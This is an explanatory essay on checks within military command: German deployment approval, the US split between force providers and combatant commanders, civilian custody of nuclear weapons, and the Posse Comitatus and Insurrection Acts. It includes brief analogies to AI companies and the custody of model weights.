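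German law addresses the first objection by letting the government send troops at once if danger is imminent, or if public debate would endanger people whom soldiers are trying to rescue. The government must then ask the Bundestag for approval without delay, and end the mission if the Bundestag refuses. German aircraft began evacuating people from Kabul on 16 August 2021, and the Bundestag approved the mission nine days later, while it was still under way. This arrangement lets the government act by surprise without letting it wage war for months on its own authority. The need for surprise also doesn't explain why Congress could not vote on the Iran war in its third month.

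However, the exception for imminent danger allows a government to complete a short operation without a vote. In February 2011, German military planes carrying armed soldiers flew into Libya and evacuated 132 people in one day. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2015 that judges can fully review a government's claim of imminent danger, but that an operation which ends before the Bundestag can vote needs only a full report afterwards, not approval. Under that rule, a legislature has little control over a single night of air strikes, although it can stop a long war. Germany has never used the exception for a surprise attack on another country, so it is unknown how its judges would treat one.

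## Separating those who prepare forces from those who command them

In the United States, the officials who recruit, train and equip a brigade have no authority to send it into battle. It fights under a general who did not raise it. Congress wrote this separation into law in 1958, but the armed services largely got around it until the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986.

### Service chiefs who kept hold of their forces

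Until 1947 the United States had separate War and Navy departments, and only the president stood above both. Congress then put the Army, the Navy and a new Air Force under a single Secretary of Defense (Inamete 2022, *The Unified Combatant Command System*). The country also had "unified" commands left over from the Second World War, each of which controlled forces from several services in one part of the world. At first one service ran each command on behalf of the others, so a service chief in Washington could still direct a war.

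President Dwight Eisenhower, who had commanded the Normandy invasion, told Congress in 1958 that "separate ground, sea and air warfare is gone forever". A reform act that year removed the services from the operational chain of command. On paper, orders now ran from the president to the Secretary of Defense to the unified commander, and the services were responsible only for preparing forces.

But each unified commander still commanded troops through one subordinate per service, who depended on that service for money, supplies and promotion. Admiral William Crowe, who led the unified command for the Pacific in the 1980s, complained that these officers "stood between me and the forces in the field". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Goldwater-Nichols at 30* (2016), Crowe added that service chiefs could use their control of administration, logistics and training to get around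 a unified commander. The chiefs also advised the president collectively as the Joint Chiefs of Staff, where in practice any one of them could block a recommendation.

Three operations turned this into a political problem. In April 1980 American forces tried to rescue 53 hostages from Tehran. Only six of eight helicopters reached the meeting point in the Iranian desert, one of those then broke down, and the commanders called off the mission. As the force left, a helicopter hit a transport plane and eight servicemen died. The units had trained separately and first met in the desert, where the senior officer counted four commanders with incompatible radios. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later testified that every service had wanted a part in the raid. Better organisation might not have saved the mission, though, because helicopters can break down under any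 chain of command.

The invasion of Grenada in October 1983 succeeded, but soldiers on the island could not radio the ships offshore. Some Army officers flew out to a ship to arrange air support and borrowed a Navy radio, but they lacked the codes to use it. Navy aircraft mistakenly attacked an Army headquarters and wounded 17 soldiers.

Two days before that invasion, a bomb had killed 241 American servicemen at the Marine barracks in Beirut. The bombing is the clearest case of the fault Crowe described. European Command was nominally in charge of the Marines, but its deputy commander, General Smith, said it could only advise them on antiterrorism training, which the Navy and Marine Corps controlled. Investigators found 31 units in Beirut that reported directly to the Pentagon.

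### Two chains of command

The 1986 act kept the division of 1958 and gave the commanders enough power to make it real. Orders now travel down two chains.

| Level | Operations | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Top | President | President |
| Second | Secretary of Defense | Secretary of Defense |
| Third | Commander of a combatant command | Secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force |
| Fourth | Commanders of forces in the region | Service chief, then training and supply commands |
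| What the chain decides | Where a unit goes and what it does there | Who joins, and how the service trains, equips, pays and promotes them |

A combatant command has forces from several services, is responsible for a region or a function, and answers to the Secretary of Defense. In 2022 there were 11 of these commands. Seven had geographical areas, such as the Middle East for Central Command and orbit for Space Command. The other four had functions, such as Transportation Command, which moves forces around the world. Military planners call these commands "force employers" and call the organisations that prepare units "force providers".

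Three sections of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* set out how the chains work together.

**Section 162** requires the service secretaries to assign forces to combatant commands as the Secretary of Defense directs. Unassigned forces stay with their service. Only the Secretary of Defense can authorise the transfer of an assigned force from one command to another, under procedures the president has approved. The 1986 version required the services to assign almost all their forces. Since 2016 they have had to assign only those the Secretary of Defense specifies, so a commander who needs more forces must usually request them.

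Section 164 allows the commander, among other powers, to direct all aspects of operations, joint training and logistics, set the chain of command below, and suspend subordinates. The commander also approves as much of the administration, supply and discipline as the mission requires. Under this section, a European Command general worried about a truck bomb could order the Marines to prepare for one.

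Section 163 covers the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the highest-ranking officer in the American armed forces. The 1986 act made the chairman the president's principal military adviser, a role the chiefs had previously held as a committee. The president may send orders to combatant commanders through the chairman, and presidents normally do. The Secretary may also ask the chairman to oversee the commands, but the section states that this "does not confer any command authority". Another section bars the chairman from commanding any of the armed forces.

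A deployment order sent to a general from the chairman's office gets its legal force from the Secretary or the president. A chairman who wanted to move troops without their approval would have to forge that approval. This arrangement keeps the officer with the best view of the whole military from directing any of it, but it depends on the recipients knowing whose decision they are carrying out.

### How a brigade changes hands

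Suppose that the general in charge of Central Command wants 4,000 soldiers to guard bases in Kuwait for nine months. Central Command has few troops of its own. The Army has a suitable brigade in Colorado, which it has not assigned to any combatant command. In simplified form, the routine procedure looks like this:

| Step | Who acts | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Central Command describes the task, the numbers and the dates | The Joint Staff, which works for the chairman, can question the need and send the request back |
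| Choice of unit | The Army proposes a brigade and explains what that brigade could then not do elsewhere | The Army can object or offer a substitute, but cannot veto |
| Advice | The chairman weighs the request against those of other commands | The chairman can advise against it, but cannot veto |
| Decision | The Secretary of Defense signs the order | The Secretary can refuse, unless the president overrules |
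| Movement | The Army readies the brigade and Transportation Command moves it | Both may refuse only an unlawful order |
| Transfer | Central Command takes operational control | Only the Secretary or the president can stop the transfer |
| Return | Operational control goes back to the Army on the date in the order | Central Command can ask for more time, but the Secretary decides |

Operational control is the authority to assign tasks to a unit and direct how it carries them out. For nine months, the Central Command general can move the brigade between bases, split it among several or place it under another officer. If a crisis breaks out in Europe, the general cannot lend the brigade to European Command without another decision by the Secretary.

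The Army keeps administrative control, which is authority over the brigade's personnel, supply, training and discipline. It still pays and promotes the soldiers, replaces the injured, repairs the vehicles and handles most misconduct. It does this through its own headquarters in the region, so the colonel who leads the brigade has two superiors. If Central Command wants more guards on the gate and the Army wants the same soldiers at gunnery practice, the mission normally comes first. If they cannot agree, the Secretary decides.

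This procedure can take months, but in a crisis the Secretary can decide at once and leave the paperwork for later. After a crowd attacked the American embassy in Baghdad on 31 December 2019, the Secretary ordered about 750 paratroopers to the region, and some were on their way within a day.

### Where the chains meet

If the general who wants to arrest the legislature is the Army's chief of staff, the act is a real obstacle. The chief can train and equip the brigade in Colorado but has no authority to send it on an operation, so its colonel has a clear legal reason to refuse. A regional commander with the same plan can direct troops, but only those the Secretary has supplied, and depends on the services for replacements and ammunition.

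A Secretary of Defense who is plotting faces neither obstacle, since both chains run through the Secretary and the president. The Secretary can use one order to direct the Army to send the brigade and the regional commander to use it. Before the Secretary signs, everyone else in the procedure can only object, delay or advise. After that, they can legally refuse only if the order is unlawful, which would also be true if a single chain did everything.

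The president has even more freedom. Under section 162, the operational chain runs through the Secretary to the combatant commander "unless otherwise directed by the President", so a president could remove either of them from the chain. The president can also waive, in the national interest, section 164's requirement that combatant commanders have experience working with other services.

Congress made these choices deliberately. The act lists eight aims, the first of which includes strengthening civilian authority in the Defense Department. Others are to make the commanders clearly responsible for their missions and to give them matching authority. None of the aims is to limit the president. Congress wanted unity of command, in which one person directs each operation, and achieved it partly by taking vetoes away from the service chiefs. Removing those vetoes may have made an unlawful order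 from the top slightly easier to carry out.

Separating the two roles means that more people learn of an order. Moving a brigade involves a written order and the staff and lawyers of at least two large headquarters, any of whom might warn Congress or resign. But the Secretary and the president can replace many of them, and a president's power to dismiss senior officers has few practical limits. To give the preparing side a veto over the Secretary, Congress would have to put it under someone the Secretary cannot overrule, such as the civilian Atomic Energy Commission when it held the nuclear stockpile. Similarly, if an AI company separated the staff who train its models from the staff who deploy them but kept both under one chief executive, the training staff would have no veto over the chief executive.

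### Commands that do both jobs

In November 1986, six weeks after Goldwater-Nichols became law, Congress made an exception to the two-chain system. It ordered the creation of Special Operations Command, partly because of the failure in Iran. The services had tended to neglect their commandos in favour of tanks, ships and aircraft. Congress therefore let the new command write its own budget, train its forces and buy equipment that only they need. The services still recruit and pay the soldiers and provide ordinary equipment.

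Congress added safeguards to this combination of roles. The commander of the region where a special operation takes place commands it, unless the president or the Secretary directs otherwise. Since 2016, Special Operations Command has also answered to the Secretary through a civilian assistant secretary on matters of preparing forces. The command therefore prepares forces mainly for others to direct, though it can run missions itself.

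Speed is the main advantage of combining the jobs. *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) reports that the Pentagon put a group that develops drones and other autonomous weapons under Special Operations Command partly because of that command's flexible purchasing authority. The disadvantage is that one commander must pay for both this year's missions and future equipment from the same budget. General Bryan Fenton, then the head of the command, told senators in 2025 that its buying power had fallen by 14%. He warned of "tough choices that challenge current missions and put modernization at risk" (Senate Armed Services Committee hearing transcript, 2026).

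Cyber Command, which became a full combatant command in 2018, follows a similar model. It sets training standards, has controlled most of the budget for military cyber teams since 2024, and runs many operations itself because an attack on a computer network may cross several regions. The services still recruit the operators and do much of the training. Some members of Congress want a separate cyber service because the services do this work unevenly.

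Presidents can also combine the two jobs without a new law. When President Trump ordered the creation of Space Command in a December 2018 memorandum, he made it the joint provider and joint trainer of forces for space operations. Congress created the Space Force a year later, and the new service took over most of that work.

The Army has brought the preparation and command of its forces closer together. Forces Command used to prepare most of the Army's units in the United States. In December 2025 the Army merged it with Army North and Army South, the headquarters through which Northern Command and Southern Command direct soldiers (Sampson 2025, *Army stands up Western Hemisphere Command in major force restructure*). The new command still needs the Secretary's order before it can send a brigade abroad, but officers who once argued over a request may now work for the same general.

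### Better operations and larger staffs

Supporters of Goldwater-Nichols usually point to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified that nobody was accusing the services of fighting each other and that the act had helped. However, the coalition might well have won under the old arrangements, since it had months to prepare against a much weaker opponent.

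Admiral Leighton Smith's account of the relief mission to Kurds in northern Iraq that year is better evidence, because it concerns the old fault directly. The Congressional Research Service quotes Smith as saying that the commanders knew exactly whom they worked for, and that the services no longer telephoned them from Washington with instructions. Inamete also credits the act with changing officers' loyalties, since they now had to work outside their own service to become generals or admirals. Critics reply that this requirement takes officers away from learning their own trade.

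The reform did not make headquarters smaller. The Congressional Research Service notes complaints that the act failed to curb staff growth in the Secretary's office and the defence agencies. The combatant commands grew too. Government auditors found that the commands they examined had about 10,100 authorised positions in 2012, roughly 50 per cent more than in 2001. Each regional command has its own planners, intelligence analysts and supply experts, many of whom duplicate work done in Washington.

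Robert Gates, Secretary of Defense from 2006 to 2011, had a different complaint. Troops in Iraq needed vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, while the services preferred to spend money preparing for the large conventional wars they expected later. Gates had to go around the normal process to get the vehicles, and concluded that the department was "structured to plan and prepare for war, but not to fight one". Separating the two jobs lets the services protect long-term projects from immediate demands, but those demands can include the needs of troops already at war.

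Commanders in the field can also demand too much. They usually serve for two or three years and do not pay for the brigades and ships they request, so they have little reason to ask for fewer. The services are later left with tired crews and missed training. In 2017 two American destroyers, the *Fitzgerald* and the *John S. McCain*, collided with merchant ships in separate accidents in Asian waters, and 17 sailors died. Navy reviews attributed the collisions to poor seamanship and to a habit of meeting the demand for ships by postponing training. That June, 37% of the warfare certifications for cruisers and destroyers based in Japan had expired. Navy leaders could have objected more strongly to the requests, but they kept agreeing to them.

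### Redrawing the commands in 2025 and 2026

The president sets the number of combatant commands and their responsibilities in the Unified Command Plan. The president must notify Congress of major changes, but Congress does not vote on them. *Memorandum on Revisions to the 2022 Unified Command Plan* (Trump, 2025) approved one revision on 14 March 2025, and the White House's *Unified Command Plan Change* (2025) records another on 23 May. Each memorandum is a few sentences long and relies on the president's authority as commander in chief. *It's Time To Restructure the U.S. Military's Command Plan* (Peters) urged the administration to use this authority to reorganise the commands around deterring China.

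Some of the changes that followed were small. In June 2025 the Defense Department moved Greenland from European Command to Northern Command, according to the Congressional Research Service. A year later, Indo-Pacific Command returned to its pre-2018 name, Pacific Command (Simkins, *Fair winds, INDOPACOM*, 2026). In August 2026 Southern Command moved its campaign of strikes on alleged drug boats into a new joint task force for the Western Hemisphere (Peralta, *U.S. military quietly redraws command map in the Western Hemisphere*, 2026).

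In December 2025, Pentagon officials had a much more ambitious plan to reduce the 11 commands to eight and merge Northern and Southern Commands into an Americas Command, according to Small Wars Journal's *Significant Overhaul Proposed for U.S. Combatant Command Structure* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the plan would also put Central, European and Africa Commands under a new International Command. With fewer commanders reporting directly to the Secretary, orders might travel faster.

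By September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and robots, which Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, described as the military's 12th combatant command. In the same speech, Hegseth said the services would cut 20% of their roughly 800 positions for generals and admirals by 1 January 2027, according to the Associated Press' *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals* (2026).

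The idea began lower in the chain of command. In the spring, General Francis Donovan set up an autonomous warfare command inside Southern Command, according to *Southcom Establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). In late April, Hegseth told Congress that the military would soon have a "sub-unified" command for autonomous weapons, which DefenseScoop (2026) explains a combatant commander can create with the Secretary's approval. The command Hegseth announced in September would have a four-star commander and full combatant command status by 1 October 2027, according to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026).

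This command would probably prepare forces as well as employ them. Hegseth gave it the job of overseeing the rollout of autonomous systems, which is largely a matter of preparing forces. Supporters of a similar proposal in Congress wanted the proposed command to test equipment and buy some items directly from the market (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*). The services would keep a role, since each is to set up its own component of the new command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). If the command follows the Special Operations Command model, a regional commander would still direct most of its drones in combat.

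Congress can influence these plans mainly by controlling funds and requiring studies. Small Wars Journal reported that lawmakers wanted an assessment of costs and risks before releasing funds for the eight-command plan. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Pfluger, June 2026) proposed a review of the whole command structure, with a report due by 28 February 2028. The Autonomous Warfare Command needs start-up money from a budget bill whose passage was in doubt in late October (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*).

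## Holding nuclear weapons apart from the power to use them

From 1947 to 1967, a civilian agency that the Secretary of Defense could not overrule held some or all of America's finished nuclear weapons. Its share fell from the whole stockpile to about 6%, which it gave up voluntarily. The military argued throughout that it could not fight a sudden war with weapons that somebody else kept.

### A civilian owner for the bomb

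The Army ran the project that built the first atomic bombs, and still owned the weapons when Congress began debating the future of atomic energy in late 1945. The first bill, which the Army helped draft, would have let serving officers sit on the governing board and fill its top two jobs. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it, and Congress turned to a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. According to *The Manhattan Project*, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, objected that McMahon's bill put the weapons in civilian custody. President Harry Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946.

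The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The Commission received every existing weapon and the plants that made material for new ones. It could build bombs only with the president's express consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year. A committee of officers could monitor the Commission's weapons work and appeal to the president through the service secretaries. Section 6 let the president direct the Commission "from time to time" to deliver weapons to the armed forces.

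*US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, points out that the act did not settle who could order a nuclear attack. Truman had ordered a halt to atomic bombing after Nagasaki, but no official policy assigned the decision to anyone. In May 1948 the Secretary of the Army, Kenneth Royall, suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might authorise the use of atomic bombs. The historian Wellerstein (2025) identifies NSC-30, a National Security Council paper of September 1948, as the first official document to reserve that decision for the president. Before then, the generals' lack of bombs partly made up for the absence of a rule about using them.

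### The dispute of 1948

General Kenneth Nichols set out the military's case in a memorandum that appears in the Pentagon's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense for Atomic Energy, 1978). Nichols wanted one line of responsibility from the president to the units that would fight. He warned that where "a single function is to be controlled by two masters", simple confusion may keep someone from acting. Planners had to know where each weapon was and whether it worked, and crews needed to practise on the weapons they would use.

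The Commission replied that the military lacked the skills to look after the bombs. Norris Bradbury, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said the bombs needed constant inspection by experts, and that scientists learned how to improve them by inspecting them. This argument was bound to weaken as soldiers learned the work. The Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, argued more from principle. He told Truman that the real question was whether civilians or soldiers should control such a weapon.

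Both sides met Truman on 21 July 1948, four weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. When the Secretary of the Air Force compared the bomb to a product that salesmen help to improve, Truman answered, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." Royall complained that it made no sense to spend 98% of the atomic budget on weapons and then not use them. Wellerstein takes this account from Lilienthal's diary, which is hardly neutral, but there is no doubt that Truman refused the transfer. In a public statement that the Truman Library (1948) reproduces, he called custody of atomic weapons a proper function "of the civil authorities".

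Civilian custody already relied on few civilians. By 1950 one storage site had 11 Commission employees and about 500 military personnel, about 200 of them guards. The Commission employees could not have stopped the guards by force, but they could refuse to release a weapon and tell Washington if someone took one. An officer who ignored them would have known he was breaking the law.

### How the weapons changed hands

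The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Korean War began the following June. Early American bombs had a separate nuclear core, so Truman could send the non-nuclear parts overseas while the Commission kept the cores at home. Presidents then handed over more to the military in stages. The dates below and the shares for 1954, 1959 and 1966 come from the Pentagon history. The shares for 1953 and 1961 come from *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012).

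| Date | Step | Share in military hands |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1950 | Bombs without cores go to Britain, Guam and an aircraft carrier | No complete weapons |
| April 1951 | Truman releases a small number of cores for Guam | Not published |
| January 1953 | Dwight Eisenhower becomes president | A few dozen of about 1,000 weapons |
| June 1953 | Eisenhower releases cores to match the bombs at some overseas sites and on ships | Not published |
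| December 1954 | Eisenhower approves storage at bases in the United States | Planned to rise from 19% to about 40%, apparently of all cores |
| February 1959 | The military receives all weapons at bases and on ships, including the most powerful | About 82% |
| January 1961 | Eisenhower leaves office | About 90% of some 18,000 |
| Mid-1966 | The Commission may keep 1,800 weapons | About 94% |
| February 1967 | Lyndon Johnson orders the transfer of the rest | All |

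The Commission never had a veto over the president. When its chairman, Gordon Dean, heard in April 1951 that the Joint Chiefs had asked for complete weapons, he called the White House and learned that Truman had already agreed.

Eisenhower tried for a few years to disperse the weapons without giving up civilian custody of the largest. From 1955 the Commission kept custody of those with a yield above 600 kilotons, roughly forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and had to post its own custodians on the military bases and warships that held them. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson complained that a civilian aboard a ship, however well disguised, could tip off an enemy about the ship's weapons. The Commission agreed in 1956 to let military officers act as its custodians on ships, and in 1957 extended this to bases. The two institutions still formally shared control, but a ship's captain now held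 the bombs on the Commission's behalf and also commanded the crew who would use them.

Speed was the military's best argument for custody, and it got stronger. A practice alert in June 1955 exposed serious delays in authorising the release of weapons. From 1956, several senior commanders could declare a defence emergency without asking the president first, which would automatically transfer everything the Commission still held to the military. A 1960 agreement moved that power up to the Joint Chiefs or their superiors. By the 1960s, missiles stood ready with warheads attached, and according to the Pentagon history, the time for decisions had shrunk from hours to minutes. A separate custodian cannot easily keep a warhead that has to be mounted on the military's missile, and a separate custodian for AI weights will face a similar problem once a model is running on its user's computers.

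Wellerstein doubts that technology forced the change, because designers could have kept the cores separate if presidents had cared enough about civilian custody. He also points to the Commission's later members, who fought less hard than Lilienthal had. By 1966 the Commission itself proposed handing over the rest, which would cut 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year.

The Commission once used its position to get a president to reconsider an order. Four days before leaving office in January 1961, Eisenhower ordered it to release another batch of weapons. The Commission held them back and told the new president, John F. Kennedy, that it wanted to give him time to review the order. It was worried about sending more weapons to Europe and about the erosion of civilian control. The Joint Chiefs protested. In May Kennedy approved the plan, except for additional weapons meant for allied forces. The episode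 shows that a custodian without a veto can still delay a release for a few months while a president reviews it. But it is weak evidence of how much harm a delay would do in a crisis, because production was running so late that this one did little practical harm.

### Two keys for allied missiles

Offering nuclear weapons to allies raised a harder custody question. At a NATO meeting in December 1957, the United States proposed storing warheads in Europe under American custody and releasing them to allied forces if war came. American law barred foreign governments from possessing American atomic weapons, so an allied squadron could own the aircraft or missile but not the warhead.

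Some missiles had to be ready to fire at short notice, with the warhead already attached. The governments adopted a dual-key arrangement for these missiles, in which an American officer held one key, an officer of the host country held the other, and a launch required both. American warheads reached England under this arrangement in October 1958.

This arrangement divided control more strongly than the Commission's custody had, because an American president could order the Commission to hand over a bomb but could not order a British officer to turn a key. Each government had a veto, and neither could dismiss the other's officer.

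American control was looser for allied aircraft. In 1960 allied planes began to stand on alert with American bombs loaded and an American custodian watching. The Defense Department considered this sufficient custody, because an ally would have to use force to take the weapon. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy disagreed with each other. Representative Chet Holifield thought an American beside a parked aircraft kept custody much as a soldier guarding a storage bunker did, but that custody ended "after the wheels are up". Senator Clinton Anderson thought that loading the bomb already meant sharing possession, and that Congress would have to change the law to allow it.

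Holifield led a tour of the European bases in late 1960. The resulting report accused the Defense and State Departments of failing to comply with the intent of the law and of keeping Congress uninformed. It also recommended fitting every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe with a new kind of lock that would open only with a code.

### Coded locks

Kennedy shared these doubts. According to the National Security Archive, he wondered whether control of the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law", and he stopped sending more weapons until plans for the locks were under way. On 6 June 1962 he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, including those held by American forces.

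In a memorandum attached to The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things a lock on a nuclear weapon might do. It might stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal requirement of American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, or make a stolen weapon useless. Wiesner judged that existing precautions already partly addressed the first danger, and that the equipment of the day could not make a stolen weapon useless. Fitting the locks to every NATO weapon would cost about $23 million.

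The government gave the programme the highest national priority in March 1963 (The President and the Bomb, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*). It moved more slowly on weapons at home. That August the Defense Department put off a decision on locks for Minuteman, its main land-based missile, until it had studied a feasibility report (Rizzuto, *Permissive link for Minuteman*).

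A lock does part of what the Commission's storage sites did. A unit can keep a weapon loaded and ready but cannot set it off until a higher headquarters sends the code, which takes much less time than the Commission would have needed to hand over a bomb.

Who a lock restrains depends on where the code is kept. Wiesner noted that officials could place it at any level of command, including with the American custodian on the spot. Keeping the code in Washington restrains every officer in Europe, while keeping it at the base restrains the pilots and guards but not the custodian, and leaves the weapon about as ready for use as it was without the lock.

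### Did military custody make the weapons safer?

It arguably did. When Eisenhower approved a new round of transfers in November 1956, he made the Defense Department responsible for the safety and security of every weapon it received, so it was clear whom to blame if something went wrong. The people who handled the weapons daily were also trained to use them. Under the older arrangement, the Commission's custodians depended on military guards and largely on military communications, so it is hard to see what protection they added at a remote base.

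The Commission also kept a say in safety after it lost most of the weapons. In a November 1963 memorandum to both the Secretary of Defense and the Commission's chairman, Kennedy approved procedures for writing nuclear safety rules (Rizzuto and Kelly, 2018). The locks also addressed the danger of American bombs on the runway at an allied airfield, which civilian storage sites in New Mexico could not.

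However, the weapons left central storage as they changed hands, and many ended up on aircraft. In January 1966 an American bomber collided with a tanker over Palomares in Spain and dropped four hydrogen bombs, two of which scattered plutonium over the countryside. A civilian custodian at the bomber's home base would not have prevented the collision. Most of the added risk of accidents came from dispersing the weapons, which presidents had begun to do while the Commission still had custody of some of them. But the military wanted custody largely so that it could disperse the weapons, so the effects of custody and dispersal are hard to separate completely.

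Wellerstein thinks civilian custody mattered most in its first years, when the military was enthusiastic about the bomb and few rules governed its use. He concedes that the Commission did not keep the stockpile small. By the time the Commission gave up its last weapons, presidential authority over their use was well established and locks on the weapons were becoming more common, so a civilian custodian had less to prevent.

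### The president's sole authority

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, and its weapons work passed to the Department of Energy in 1977. Since 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous agency within that department, has designed, built and maintained the warheads. The Air Force and Navy hold the finished weapons. Only the president may order their use, although presidents have sometimes delegated that power. In 1956 Eisenhower gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States.

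The old power to direct deliveries to the military survives almost word for word in *42 USC 2121*. The civilian agency could slow the production of new warheads, but it could not stop an attack with the thousands the services already have.

These arrangements guard well against a rogue colonel but do very little to stop a president who gives a reckless order through the proper channels, because the codes exist to allow that order to be carried out. No law requires the Secretary of Defense or anyone else to agree. Officers must refuse an unlawful order, but they would have only minutes to decide whether a launch order was unlawful. In 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House, although he had no clear legal authority to add that step.

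Some members of Congress have proposed requiring a declaration of war before a president could use nuclear weapons first, but Congress has not enacted such a requirement. Defenders of the president's sole authority point out that a missile from Russia could arrive in about half an hour, which leaves no time for a vote and perhaps not even for a second signature. The short warning time is a good reason to let one person order retaliation, but a much weaker reason to let one person start a nuclear war, because a president who plans to strike first can usually choose when.

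## The ban on using soldiers as police

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use American soldiers as police, for example to arrest a shoplifter, unless the Constitution or Congress has made an exception. The ban applies even to the president, who can order a nuclear strike alone. Most divisions of military authority require a second official to agree to an order, but this one prohibits a whole class of orders, no matter who agrees to them.

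### One sentence from 1878

A posse comitatus (Latin for "power of the county") was a group of men a sheriff could summon to help enforce the law. US federal marshals had a similar power from the country's first years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* explains that they could also call on soldiers.

The Act is a single sentence that punishes anyone who "willfully" uses any part of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force "as a posse comitatus or otherwise to execute the laws". The maximum prison term is two years. The Act exempts uses that the Constitution or an act of Congress has "expressly authorized". The word "expressly" was a compromise between the House, whose bill had no constitutional exception, and the Senate, whose bill had a looser one.

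The Act came out of the end of Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when federal troops stayed in the South and protected the rights of freed slaves. During the 1876 presidential election, soldiers stood near polling places in Florida, South Carolina and Louisiana. The Republican Rutherford Hayes became president after disputed counts in those states, and Southern Democrats set out to remove the troops. Representative William Kimmel, who introduced the bill, warned that a president could provoke resistance, send soldiers against it and "in the name of order substitute his will for law".

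Judge Charles Breyer retells this history in *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruling that applied the Act to Los Angeles. He concedes that such principles were probably not the main motive, and that Congress was in many ways deciding whether Black Southerners could vote.

The 1878 text named only the Army. Congress added the Air Force in 1956, and the Navy, Marine Corps and Space Force in 2021. Before 2021, Pentagon rules held the Navy and Marines to much the same standard. The Coast Guard is exempt because Congress gave it police powers. The Act covers National Guard members once the president has called them into federal service, but not while they are under a governor's command, even in federally funded Title 32 status.

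### What counts as executing the laws

Courts had little reason to define "execute the laws" until 1973, when armed Native American activists occupied the village of Wounded Knee in South Dakota. FBI agents and marshals besieged it for ten weeks with armoured vehicles, supplies and advice from the military. Prosecutors later charged people with obstructing officers lawfully doing their duty. The defendants argued that the officers had acted unlawfully because the Army's help broke the Act.

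Different trial judges answered with different tests:

- **Direct use:** whether civilian officers made direct, active use of soldiers to enforce the law.
- **Pervasion:** whether the military's help pervaded the work of the civilian officers.
- **Compulsion:** whether soldiers subjected civilians to power that was "regulatory, proscriptive, or compulsory", meaning that they controlled people's conduct, forbade it or used force.

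The choice of test affected the verdicts. The judge who applied the pervasion test acquitted the defendants of obstruction, while the judge who applied the compulsion test convicted. Courts now usually treat the tests as alternatives, so military involvement that fails any one of them violates the Act.

| What the military does | Direct use | Pervasion | Compulsion | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
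| Lends police an armoured vehicle, which an officer drives | No | No | No | Lawful |
| Holds a perimeter while federal agents search a farm | Disputed | Depends on the number of soldiers and their role | Yes, if soldiers turn people away | Disputed |
| Arrests a suspect | Yes | Not from one arrest | Yes | A crime, unless an exception applies |

Precedents on military perimeters are mixed. In *Bissonette v. Haig* (1985), residents of Wounded Knee sued over the siege, and an appeals court allowed their claim that an armed perimeter had unlawfully confined them to proceed. In two drug cases from the 1990s, another appeals court found no violation when the Navy provided "backup security" for searches of ships. But those searches took place at sea, where there were no passers-by to turn back.

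Soldiers can also break the Act without confronting anyone. In *United States v. Dreyer* (2015), a Navy investigator searched for people sharing child pornography online, which led to a civilian's arrest. The court held that this broke the Act because the investigator's work pervaded civilian law enforcement. By contrast, the Navy did not break the Act when it housed and transported a prisoner whom the FBI had already arrested.

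### The Insurrection Act

The largest exception is the Insurrection Act, a group of statutes that began in 1792 and now makes up sections 251 to 255 of Title 10. Once a president validly invokes it, soldiers may make arrests.

| Section | What must be happening | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 251 | An insurrection against a state's government | The state legislature must ask, or the governor if it cannot meet; the president then decides |
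| 252 | Obstruction or rebellion that makes it "impracticable" to enforce federal law through the courts | The president |
| 253, first part | Violence or conspiracy that deprives people of constitutional rights, which the state cannot or will not protect | The president |
| 253, second part | Violence or conspiracy that obstructs federal law or impedes justice under it | The president |

Section 254 requires the president to issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse and go home within a limited time. This requirement is easy to meet, because the president can publish the proclamation and send troops on the same day. The Act requires no vote in Congress and sets no date on which the troops must leave.

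The original law was stricter. Before a president could call out the militia against people obstructing federal law, a federal judge had to report that the courts and marshals could not stop them. In 1794, George Washington obtained such a finding before marching against the Whiskey Rebellion, a tax revolt in Pennsylvania. Congress dropped the requirement the next year, and in 1807 it let presidents use the regular Army and Navy as well.

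Breyer wrote that the current Act "imposes meaningful guardrails" because it requires a state's request, a breakdown of the courts or a failure by local officials. This summary leaves out the second part of section 253, which has none of these conditions. Read literally, that part would cover a small conspiracy to obstruct a federal officer. The Supreme Court also ruled in 1827 that the president judges whether an emergency exists, and courts have been reluctant to second-guess that judgment.

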